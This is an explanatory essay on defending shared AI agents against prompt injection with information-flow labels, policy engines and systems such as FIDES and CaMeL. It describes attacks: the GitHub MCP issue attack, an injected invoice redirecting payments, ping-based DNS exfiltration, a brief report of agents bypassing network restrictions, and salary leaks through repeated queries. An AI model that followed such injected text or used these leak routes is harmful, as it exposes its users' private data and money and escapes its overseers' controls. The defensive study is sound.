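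The label can be wrong even when everyone acts honestly. Tom asked the assistant to file Orla's invoice with the release records, which he was entitled to do. If those records are in the team's private repository, the assistant saves an outsider's document in a place that the server labels as trusted. When the assistant opens the file next month to check Orla's bank details, they have a more trusted label than they had when they arrived.

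A plain "trusted" label is also too broad for Maya and Tom. Tom can write to the repository because he owns the code, which is a good reason to trust his files about code but not to let the agent move Maya's money because of a file called "approved payments". A writer set containing Tom and Orla would show the problem in both cases, if the system stored it with the file instead of working out a new label from the file's location.

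### What a signature proves

Cryptography can protect a record of origin as it moves between systems. A *digital signature* is a piece of data computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The model can't do this check by reading, so ordinary software has to do it and record the result as a label. Software has to check a signed prompt in the same way. This is an instruction that its author signs to distinguish it from imitations.

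Sharif has proposed signatures for MCP in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to an internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. The signatures cover messages and tool definitions, so a client can notice if a tool changes after someone has approved it. The draft uses one-time numbers and time limits to prevent *replay*, in which an attacker resends a genuine signed message. Otherwise, someone could resend a signed order to pay Orla, and she could be paid twice.

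Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a related method called HMAC, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. The receiver can tell that a message came from somebody with the key and arrived unaltered. But since both sides have the key, an auditor can't use HMAC to prove which of them produced the message.

A signature on the invoice would show that it came from the holder of Orla's key and that Tom hadn't edited it. That would help by removing Tom from the writer set, but the account number could still be wrong, and a thief could have Orla's key. If Tom signed the sentence "Maya has approved it", the signature would prove only that his key signed it, which his login had more or less established already.

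Maya's signature on an approval would count for much more, because the company has given her authority over the budget. The signed text would need to include the invoice number, the amount and the account, since if she signed only the word "approved", somebody could attach her approval to a different invoice. Her authority comes from the company's policy, so an order from her to release Tom's code would carry no authority, even if her signature on it were genuine.

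*Authenticated delegation* lets people pass on part of their authority in a form that software can check. Suppose Maya signs a statement that Tom may approve payments of up to £500 to existing accounts until Friday. When Tom approves a payment, the software checks that Maya's signature is valid, that the company allows her to delegate this power, and that the payment is within the limits she set. A £50 payment to Orla's new account would fail the last check.

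MCP already has part of what this requires. It uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act on an account with a limited token instead of the owner's password. The protocol's index lists several OAuth proposals as final, including one that lets a company's identity system apply its own policy when an agent connects to a server. A token can show the payment server that the assistant may make payments from Maya's budget, but not that the account number in the request came from an invoice Tom forwarded, so the company still needs a label on the number.

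## How do labels decide whether an action may go ahead?

A label that records where Orla's bank details came from protects people only if software acts on it. The standard way to do this is *information-flow control*, in which software labels data when it arrives, carries the labels over to anything made from the data, and checks them before each action. A *policy engine*, which is ordinary software separate from the model, does the checking and can allow an action, block it or ask a person to approve it.

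### Origins

Ordinary access control decides who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. This was a problem for military computers, because a program with access to secrets could copy them into a file that anybody could read. Bell and LaPadula began a mathematical model of the problem in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), and the model became known for two rules. A program may not read data above its clearance, and it may not write to a place below it.

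In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the idea to protect integrity, so that unreliable data could not influence reliable data. In one version, the low-water mark policy, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. By similar reasoning, an agent that has just opened Orla's invoice is no more trustworthy than the invoice.

Denning worked out the general structure that such rules share in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for Bell and LaPadula's model and others like it.

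Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for people who don't trust one another and who, unlike users of a military system, have no central authority to decide how secret everything is. Each label lists the owners of the data and, for each owner, the readers that owner accepts. Maya can relax her own part of a label but not Tom's, so data made from both their files can go only to people they both accept. In one of the paper's examples, a statistics program can analyse medical data but can't release it, because the program is a reader of the data and not an owner. A shared assistant should likewise be able to read Maya's salary plan but not release it.

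### Lattices and joins

A *lattice* is a set of labels, some more restrictive than others, in which any two labels have a *join*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A lattice also has an opposite operation, which agents don't need. For some pairs of labels, such as the writer sets {Maya} and {Tom}, neither is more restrictive than the other.

Costa and colleagues describe how to join the two kinds of label that matter here:

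- For writer sets, the join is the union. If Tom could have influenced one document and Orla another, both of them could have influenced a summary of the two.
- For *reader sets*, which list everyone allowed to learn the data, the join is the intersection. Only people allowed to read both documents may read the summary.

A label that contains both kinds therefore joins with another as follows, where $W$ stands for writers and $R$ for readers:

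$$(W_1, R_1) \sqcup (W_2, R_2) = (W_1 \cup W_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

Writer sets can only grow under this operation, and reader sets can only shrink.

Denning argues that this structure follows from what it means for information to flow. If a system allows data to go from A to B and from B to C, it has to allow A to C as well, because people could get around a ban on A to C by going through B. If the company lets Orla's invoice into the release records and lets those records influence payments, it has let the invoice influence payments, even if nobody intended it. To prevent this, the company must forbid one of the two steps or keep Orla's name on the invoice in the records.

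### The labelled agent loop

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, adds labels to the usual agent loop. With writer sets, its basic loop would handle Tom's request to pay the invoice like this:

1. The software labels the inputs. The developer's instructions get the empty set, because none of the three people wrote them. Tom's note gets {Tom}, and the forwarded invoice gets {Tom, Orla}.
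2. The model reads all of this, and the software joins the labels. The context now has the writer set $\varnothing \cup \{\text{Tom}\} \cup \{\text{Tom}, \text{Orla}\} = \{\text{Tom}, \text{Orla}\}$.
3. The model requests a payment. The software gives the context's label to the request, including the choice of tool, the amount and the account number.
4. The policy engine compares the label with the policy before the payment tool runs. A payment needs a writer set within {Maya}. Since {Tom, Orla} is not within {Maya}, the payment stops.

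The first step departs from FIDES's default, which would label Tom's note as trusted and public.

If the policy allows an action, there is a fifth step. The software runs the tool and labels whatever comes back. For a tool $f$, the label of the result is

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{i} \ell_i \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{x \in \mathsf{R}(f)} \tau(x).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call the tool, $\ell_i$ is the label on its $i$th argument, and $\tau(x)$ is the label on each piece of stored data $x$ that the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same label. So if the assistant files Orla's invoice with the release records, the stored copy keeps the label {Tom, Orla}, even in a private repository.

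In Costa and colleagues' experiments, the planner receives a message when the engine blocks a call, so it can try something else. The sensible next step here would be to ask Maya. But asking her is also a tool call, and the context's writer set is still {Tom, Orla}. The policy therefore has to permit questions to Maya from any context, or the engine would block the question as well as the payment.

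Maya's reply doesn't permit the payment by itself, either. When the model reads it, the writer set becomes {Maya, Tom, Orla}, which is still not within {Maya}. Adding Maya's words doesn't remove Orla's influence. Maya could order the payment in a fresh conversation and type the account number herself, which would give the set {Maya}. Otherwise the system needs *endorsement*, a deliberate decision to treat data as more trustworthy for a stated use than its origin implies.

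### One policy for actions and one for disclosure

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all of its arguments are trusted. With writer sets, and with $A$ as the set of people who have authority over the action, the condition becomes

$$W_f \cup W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_n \subseteq A.$$

For the payment $A$ is {Maya}, and for merging code it is {Tom}.

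The second policy concerns disclosure. If a tool call sends data that the people in $S$ may read, and the people in $R$ will be able to see it, the call may proceed only if

$$R \subseteq S.$$

A message to a group chat therefore needs a reader set that includes everyone in the chat.

The disclosure policy doesn't prevent prompt injection. An outsider could still persuade the assistant to send the team a foolish message, but the message couldn't contain anything the team wasn't allowed to see. The action policy, by contrast, keeps outsiders from causing a disclosure but lets a trusted user disclose anything, on the assumption that the user meant to. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*. Declassification means deliberately letting data reach people outside its reader set, and it is robust if an attacker can't trigger it.

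Costa and colleagues check these policies only before tool calls, but they note that a designer can move the check to cover every planner decision, including the final reply. A shared assistant needs this broader check.

### Why "trusted" and "untrusted" are too few

Many systems use only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Two labels are enough when one user has authority over everything the agent does, but Tom has authority over the code and none over the budget. If the software marks his messages as trusted, he can spend Maya's money, and if it marks them as untrusted, he can't merge his own code.

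| Request | Who could have influenced it | Writers the policy accepts | Result | Result if every employee is "trusted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom asks to merge his code | {Tom} | {Tom} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maya asks to merge Tom's code | {Maya, Tom} | {Tom} | Blocked | Allowed |
| Maya orders a payment and types the account number | {Maya} | {Maya} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tom orders a payment and types the account number | {Tom} | {Maya} | Blocked | Allowed |
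| Tom asks for Orla's forwarded invoice to be paid | {Tom, Orla} | {Maya} | Blocked | Blocked |

The two-valued system gets the last row right because Orla is an outsider. It fails in the fourth row, where Tom has only to copy the number out of the invoice by hand. (With writer sets, the software would also miss Orla's influence on a number that Tom typed, but it blocks the payment anyway because Tom has no authority over it.)

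A writer set records only who could have influenced the data, and the policy determines what follows from that. If Maya hands the budget to a colleague, the company changes one line of the policy without changing any labels. Giving each message several marks, such as "trusted for code" and "trusted for payments", would also work, but somebody would have to revisit the marks on stored data whenever the company added a new kind of action or gave the budget to somebody else.

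Having only two values, trusted and untrusted, also causes trouble with disclosure. A sample Microsoft policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a post if the context is trusted. If it isn't, the policy allows the post only when everyone in the channel may read the content, and otherwise requires the user's approval. This is robust declassification, and it suits an assistant with one user, who can decide to share their own files. But if Maya and Tom shared the assistant and the software marked both as trusted, Tom could ask it to post Maya's salary plan to the team channel. The policy would allow this as an intentional disclosure, even though only Tom intended it.

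Writer sets can restrict who influences an action, but they don't prove that those people agreed to it. Suppose the company wants both Maya and Tom to approve a release that affects the code and the budget. A policy that accepts any writer set within {Maya, Tom} would let Tom order the release alone, because {Tom} is within that set. The policy engine would have to look for a recorded approval from each of them. Costa and colleagues say their loop is straightforward to extend with a history of earlier messages and actions, which a policy could use for this check.

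### The GitHub issue attack

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated what can happen when an agent has no such checks. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected an agent to both a public and a private GitHub repository. Anyone can open an issue in the public repository, and an attacker opens one that contains instructions for the agent. The user then makes an ordinary request, asking the agent to look at the open issues.

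Invariant Labs tried this on demonstration repositories with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The agent read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects. By default, the app asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

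None of the software was broken. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, which gives the agent access to private data. The user was allowed to take each step in the attack, so a check on the account's permissions would have passed them all. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Labels catch the attack because they combine what the agent has read. Using Microsoft's labels for GitHub, with T for trusted and U for untrusted, the user's request is (T, public), the attacker's issue is (U, public) and the private file is (T, private). The join is

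$$(\text{T}, \text{public}) \sqcup (\text{U}, \text{public}) \sqcup (\text{T}, \text{private}) = (\text{U}, \text{private}).$$

The issue makes the context untrusted, and the file makes it private. A public pull request now violates both of Costa and colleagues' policies, because it is a consequential action in an untrusted context and would show private data to everyone. The agent can still read the issue and the file, but it can't publish anything after reading them.

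Microsoft proposes a looser rule for this case, which blocks a public post only when the context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories can then answer issues without asking its user each time. However, an attacker's issue can still influence what the agent posts in public, as long as the agent has read nothing private. This risk seems worth accepting for comments but not for merging code.

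Invariant Labs, which sells tools for securing agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that needs no labels. This also stops the attack and is much easier to set up. But it would prevent the agent from copying a public bug fix into a private repository, even though that reveals no secret. Microsoft's rule allows this copying because it restricts only what the agent posts in public.

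### Why a model's output inherits every label

Suppose the assistant reads Orla's invoice, and then Tom writes in the same conversation, "Now merge my code." The merge's writer set is {Tom, Orla}, even though nothing about the merge came from Orla, so a policy that requires {Tom} blocks it.

Software could assign labels more precisely in an ordinary program. If a line of code adds two numbers, the result depends only on those numbers, unless the program ran that line because of some other value. A language model processes its whole context together, so any part of it may affect any word of the output. The invoice might contain a hidden sentence about which version of the code to merge, and that sentence could affect the output even if the output never mentions the invoice. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the join of all the inputs' labels.

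Labels block more actions as the conversation gets longer. By Friday the assistant may have read messages from everybody in the team and a dozen suppliers. All of them are then in the writer set, and perhaps only Maya is left in the reader set, so the policy engine blocks nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this *label explosion*. In Costa and colleagues' tests, it made an ordinary agent fail many legitimate tasks. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some data out of the model's context.

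Researchers are also looking for ways to give the output a narrower label. Costa and colleagues describe a method in which software works out which messages influenced an answer, then has the model answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer inherits only their labels. However, the first step uses the whole context, so an attacker's message might still affect which other messages the software keeps.

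*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* presents three further approaches as research problems. Labels could record how much of each source an output contains, software could remove an input and measure how the agent's actions change, or researchers could study the model's internal workings to trace the influence directly. The first two would produce estimates. If the software dropped Orla from the writer set because she had probably not influenced a payment, the policy would no longer be a guarantee.

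### What the guarantee covers

The confidentiality property that Costa and colleagues prove for their loop is called *explicit secrecy*. Take one particular sequence of tool calls, and let $g$ be its combined effect on the stored data. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the data that look the same to an outsider, written $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$, and differ only in their secrets. The sequence satisfies explicit secrecy if

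$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2).$$

If the steps stay the same, changing the secrets must not change anything the outsider can see. Copying Maya's salary plan to the team folder fails this test because different salaries would change the folder's contents.

The condition "if the steps stay the same" matters because an agent may choose different steps after reading a secret. Denning illustrates this with the program "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who sees b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, as opposed to the *explicit flow* when a program copies a value directly.

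Tom could exploit this without any copying. Suppose the assistant can open the salary plan while it works for him, and the company doesn't count opening a file as sending information. Tom asks it to open one of his files if a colleague earns more than £500,000 and another if not, then checks the files' histories to see which it opened. Each request halves the range, and since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, twenty requests would reveal any salary below about £1 million to the pound. Costa and colleagues describe such leaks as limited, which is true of each request, but repeated requests can reveal the whole salary.

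A stronger property called *non-interference* would rule this out by preventing secrets from affecting anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive. Once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call any tool that might change something visible to people without access. After opening Maya's plan, the assistant couldn't help Tom for the rest of the conversation. Explicit secrecy is a reasonable compromise, but ordinary access control is especially worth adding to a shared assistant, because the person watching its actions may also be giving it instructions. If the assistant can't open the salary plan while working for Tom, his twenty requests reveal nothing about what the plan contains.

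Blocking an action can also leak information. If the engine stops a message to Tom because the assistant has read something only Maya may see, an honest explanation reveals to him that it exists. Myers and Liskov point out that a check made before a program runs avoids this leak, because its failure can't depend on the data. Zhou and colleagues use a type checker to keep invented references out of a bibliography, and it also runs before the agent's program. To control information flow, they reuse an existing library written for ordinary programs. Such methods generally combine checks made before the program runs with checks made while it runs, so they reduce the problem without removing it.

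Integrity is better protected in one respect, because the action policy checks the label on the decision to call a tool as well as the labels on its arguments. Orla therefore can't steer the assistant into a payment by influencing which tool it chooses. But the engine only examines actions that the model requests. If Orla's email persuades the assistant that it doesn't need to warn Maya about the new bank details, the assistant makes no request for the engine to block.

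The proof also assumes the model always gives the same output for the same context, and it does not cover side channels, such as how long the agent takes or how much data it sends over the network.

### What has to be right

The policy engine needs to be ordinary software because a model would sometimes be wrong. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a checker which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and one who learned from failed attempts would do better.

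Ordinary software gives the same answer every time it receives the same labels, but that answer can be wrong if the labels are wrong. If the mail tool mislabels Orla's invoice as {Maya}, the payment goes through. The tools' descriptions must also be accurate, because the software uses them to determine which stored data a tool may read. Suppose a budget tool calculates the money left by subtracting the planned raises, but its developer listed only the budget file as a source. The result would get the budget's label, and Tom could read a figure that depends on the salary plan.

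The engine also has to check every route to the outside, because even correct labels can't stop data from leaving by an unchecked route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out but allowed "ping", a command for testing a connection. The computer looks up the other machine's name before testing the connection, so an attacker could have the agent put a secret in the name and then read it from the lookup. In 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they got round network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages.

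*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted. The engine will also enforce mistaken entries.

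## How can an agent use untrusted content without being steered by it?

Suppose Tom asks the assistant to summarise emails from Orla, an outsider, and send the summary to Maya. The company lets Tom and Maya send messages within the team, but it doesn't let outsiders cause messages to be sent. When an ordinary agent opens the emails, its context's writer set becomes {Tom, Orla}. The request to send the summary inherits that label, so the policy engine blocks it even if Orla's emails are harmless.

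Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests mentioned earlier, using GPT-4o and no attacks. An ordinary agent completed 93% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, and 99% of the banking tasks. With label checks on, it completed 20% and 38%. People won't keep using an agent that fails this often, so most designs try to keep untrusted text away from the planner while still letting the agent work with it.

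### Two models and a set of variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner has the tools and reads only what trusted people write. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content but can't call any tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs both models and keeps untrusted text in *variables*, named containers that the planner can refer to but not look into. Tom's request would go like this:

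1. The planner reads the request and asks for Orla's emails.
2. The controller fetches them, stores them in a variable called `emails`, and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails`.
4. The controller puts the actual emails into the quarantined model's prompt and stores its answer as `summary`.
5. The planner requests a message to Maya containing `summary`, and the controller fills in the text and sends it.

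If one of the emails contains an order to forward Maya's mailbox to a stranger, the only model that reads the order cannot forward anything. The planner has seen nothing from Orla, so the writer set of its context is still {Tom}. If Tom had wanted the emails forwarded without a summary, the planner could have skipped the third and fourth steps.

Orla can still influence what the summary contains. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. An email could also make the summary state that Tom has checked the new bank details, which might persuade Maya to pay. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this an unsafe data flow, because untrusted data ends up in a tool's arguments or the final answer. In an unsafe control flow, untrusted data determines what the agent does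 next. Keeping the planner away from the emails prevents only the unsafe control flow. If the system also has labels, it can at least show Maya that Orla may have influenced the summary.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. It also relies on users not pasting text from outsiders into their requests.

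### CaMeL: a program written before any data arrives

If text is hidden from the planner, the planner can't check it. Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how researchers at Google DeepMind found this weakness in his design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the planner sends the document to whatever address is in the variable, so anyone who can add text to the notes can have the document sent to themselves. Paying Orla's invoice this way would have the same problem, because the planner would send Maya's money to an account number it had never seen.

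The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. Its planner turns the user's whole request into a program before anything reads the data. For Tom's request, the program might be:

```
emails = get_emails(sender="Orla")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(recipient="Maya", body=summary)
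```

CaMeL runs the program with its own interpreter, which records where each variable came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. Here the recipient comes from Tom's request, so the message can go out. If the program had taken the recipient's address from one of the emails, the interpreter could block the message or ask the user about it, depending on the policy. It could also block a payment to an account number taken from Orla's invoice.

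The planner never sees the emails, so the company that hosts it doesn't either. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read them. But somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

A program can contain conditions, such as "if Orla mentions new bank details, warn Maya". *SPA*, which also plans before it reads, gives each step $s$ the label

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_j \lambda(x_j),$$

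where $\lambda(x_j)$ is the label of each variable that the step uses and $pc$ is the label of whatever determined that the step should run. The planner may have written every word of the warning in advance, but it still carries Orla's label because her email determines whether Maya receives it. This accounts for the implicit flows that Denning described, although it can also block harmless steps that depend on an outsider's email.

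### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, doesn't write the whole program in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and sees the results of its tool calls unless they would make the context's label more restrictive. If a piece of a result has the label $\ell$ and the context has the label $\ell_{\text{context}}$, the software puts the piece in a variable when

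$$\ell \not\sqsubseteq \ell_{\text{context}}.$$

The software can check each field separately, so it might show the planner an email's arrival time but hide the subject and body. Hiding data that the context's label already covers would not improve safety and would keep useful information from the planner.

For Tom's request, FIDES takes the same steps as Willison's design. But suppose the search finds nothing and the mail system returns a trusted message that old emails are now in an archive. FIDES's planner can read that message and search the archive, while a program written in advance would have needed a branch for this case.

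FIDES can also label the parts of a tool call separately. If $W_f$ is the writer set of the decision to send a message and $W_{\text{to}}$ is that of the recipient, the company could require

$$W_f \cup W_{\text{to}} \subseteq \{\text{Maya}, \text{Tom}\}$$

and put no limit on who influenced the body. The summary then reaches Maya even though its own writer set is {Tom, Orla}. A payment would need a stricter rule that also covered the account number.

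When the planner can't continue without reading a variable, FIDES lets it open the variable, and the context then takes on the label of the contents. Writer sets would make this happen more often in a shared assistant. A file that Maya wrote would add her name to a context labelled {Tom}, so FIDES would hide the file from the planner while it worked for Tom, even if Tom was allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues tested only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, so their results don't show how much writer sets would slow a team down.

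### When the next step depends on the document

Sending a summary is data independent, so the planner never has to read the emails. But if Tom asks the assistant to check whether Orla wants a meeting and, if she does, add it to the calendar, the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose the next step.

FIDES can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, in this case yes or no. It enforces the format with *constrained decoding*, which prevents the model from producing anything else. The planner reads the answer, and if it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable for the calendar tool. A choice from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. Orla can still determine which answer comes back, so letting the answer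 affect a consequential action is a form of endorsement.

Willison describes a similar design for finding this month's invoices in a large set of files. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. A malicious file could get itself marked as relevant, but it couldn't change the answer for any other file.

These methods work when the planner can list the possible answers beforehand. If Tom writes, "Do whatever Orla needs for the delivery", her email might ask for a form, a phone call, a change to the code or something not on the planner's list. The planner has to open the email to find out what she needs, but that adds Orla's name to the writer set, and the policy may then block the action.

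Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this distinction. Data-dependent tasks make up about a fifth of all 97 tasks, but more than two fifths of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking came from tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The policy was meant to block those actions, so these failures result from the policy's restrictions rather than from software faults.

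### FIDES's results in 2025

These are the percentages of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them. The last row is a simple average of the others.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, with label checks | FIDES, with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
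| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Checking labels lowered the ordinary agent's score by 42 points on average, and FIDES recovered only 8 of them. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks. The policy there already allowed many actions after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES's average advantage rose to 16 points.

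The security results were much better. Without label checks, attackers who placed instructions in the data succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successes against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected such cases by hand and rejected them. In some, the policy had blocked the action. In others, the attack had done something the policy allowed or had changed only the wording of a text. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some still influenced the agent.

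Costa and colleagues also had an advantage a company wouldn't have. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. They left constrained decoding out of the version they tested, so the tests did not measure the benefit of fixed-format answers.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like this one are unfair to label checks. In practice, a cautious company wouldn't let an ordinary agent take consequential actions alone, so a person would have to approve each of them. An agent with labels needs approval only for actions that fail the policy. The researchers describe *autonomy* as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without approval, but what they actually report is two related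 measures. One is the total number of approvals on the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each,

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. FIDES's planner has no access to the policy, so it may open a variable even when this will block its next planned action. Prudentia's planner has access to the labels and the rule for each tool. Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents once instead of approving each later action.

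With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, approval only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks as FIDES with less than a fifth of the approvals, but this seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. The approval totals leave out failed tasks, so they should be read together with the completion rates. FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o partly because it completed just 56% of the tasks, compared with 72% for the ordinary agent.

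Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated websites. Prudentia needed no approvals and resisted every attack, while attacks diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the planner never needed to read anything an outsider had written.

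Because of its extra planning, Prudentia with GPT-4o cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the ordinary agent with label checks, though still less than seven cents. The researchers say they had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

No people took part in these tests, so the researchers counted the approvals an agent would have needed and assumed that a person would grant them on tasks that went well. Fewer requests should make it easier to pay attention to each one, but the tests can't show whether people would notice a bad one. The tests also assume a single trusted user. In Maya and Tom's team, the software would have to send each request to the person with authority over the action, because Tom can't approve spending Maya's money.

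### A newer test with stronger models

Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. ELBA, whose type checker inspects the agent's programs, doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its agent can read some data, write another short program, and give part of the work to a subagent. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, but once it reads untrusted data, it can take only actions the data's source could be trusted with. The subagent returns its answer in a labelled container, so the main agent can pass the answer on without reading it.

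With policies enforced and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of 21 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6 across four models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). This is a small number of tasks, but ELBA kept its lead when the researchers combined each task with five attacks. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL 13 to 17. The models therefore worked fairly well with hidden data, and policy restrictions caused most of the failures. ELBA took about three times as long to run.

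All four models resisted every standard attack even without policies, so the benchmark's attacks no longer show whether either system is needed. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated attacks that always steered the model, by removing a subagent's real task whenever it received an attacker's text and leaving only the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 2,940 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

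### Can the software find out which inputs mattered?

Hidden variables help only if the planner can avoid reading the untrusted text. Once the planner has read Orla's invoice, her name stays in the writer set of Tom's later request to merge his code, unless software can show that the invoice didn't affect the request.

*RTBAS* (2025) describes a system that tries to do this by removing data. The system selects the relevant inputs using either another language model or attention scores, which indicate which parts of the context a model draws on. It then redacts the rest, so the next output can't depend on their contents and doesn't need their labels. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced the agent's usefulness by less than 2%. However, an attacker's text might influence which inputs the system keeps, a weakness it shares with the similar method that Costa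 and colleagues describe.

Other researchers try to measure the influence without removing anything. Kim and colleagues note that this usually requires access to the model's internal workings, which most commercial services don't provide. Looking for copied text can also miss influence. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) classifies how much of an input survives in a model's output, from a word-for-word copy through paraphrase and summary to a bare score or decision. Orla's email could determine a decision that contains nothing recognisable from it.

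In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) therefore track influence through paraphrases, decisions and stored memories as well as copied text. In 400 test scenarios, their system was substantially better than one modelled on FIDES at detecting when data from a source had affected a later action. This helps when investigating what went wrong, but a policy engine that relied on the detector would let an action through whenever the detector missed an influence.

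*GIF* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee. It measures the flow from an input $X$ to an output $Y$ as their *mutual information*,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H$ stands for uncertainty. The result is how much less uncertain the output becomes once the input is known. A computer has checked the proofs, but they rest on an assumption about how the model behaves near the input in question, and they don't establish that any deployed model satisfies it. Even a correct measurement wouldn't settle how much influence is acceptable. Choosing between Orla's old account and her new one takes a single bit, which is a tiny amount of information but enough to misdirect the whole payment.

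*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists lower-overhead tracking and principled rules for relaxing labels among the open problems. For Tom's merge, the company can avoid the problem by having the software start a new context with only his request, but Tom may have to repeat something he told the assistant earlier.

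## Who may endorse data, and what does an endorsement certify?

If Maya agrees to pay Orla's invoice, her agreement can change whether the policy engine accepts the invoice's account number for this payment. The decision to accept the number is an endorsement, and the number's author stays the same.

### Fit for one use

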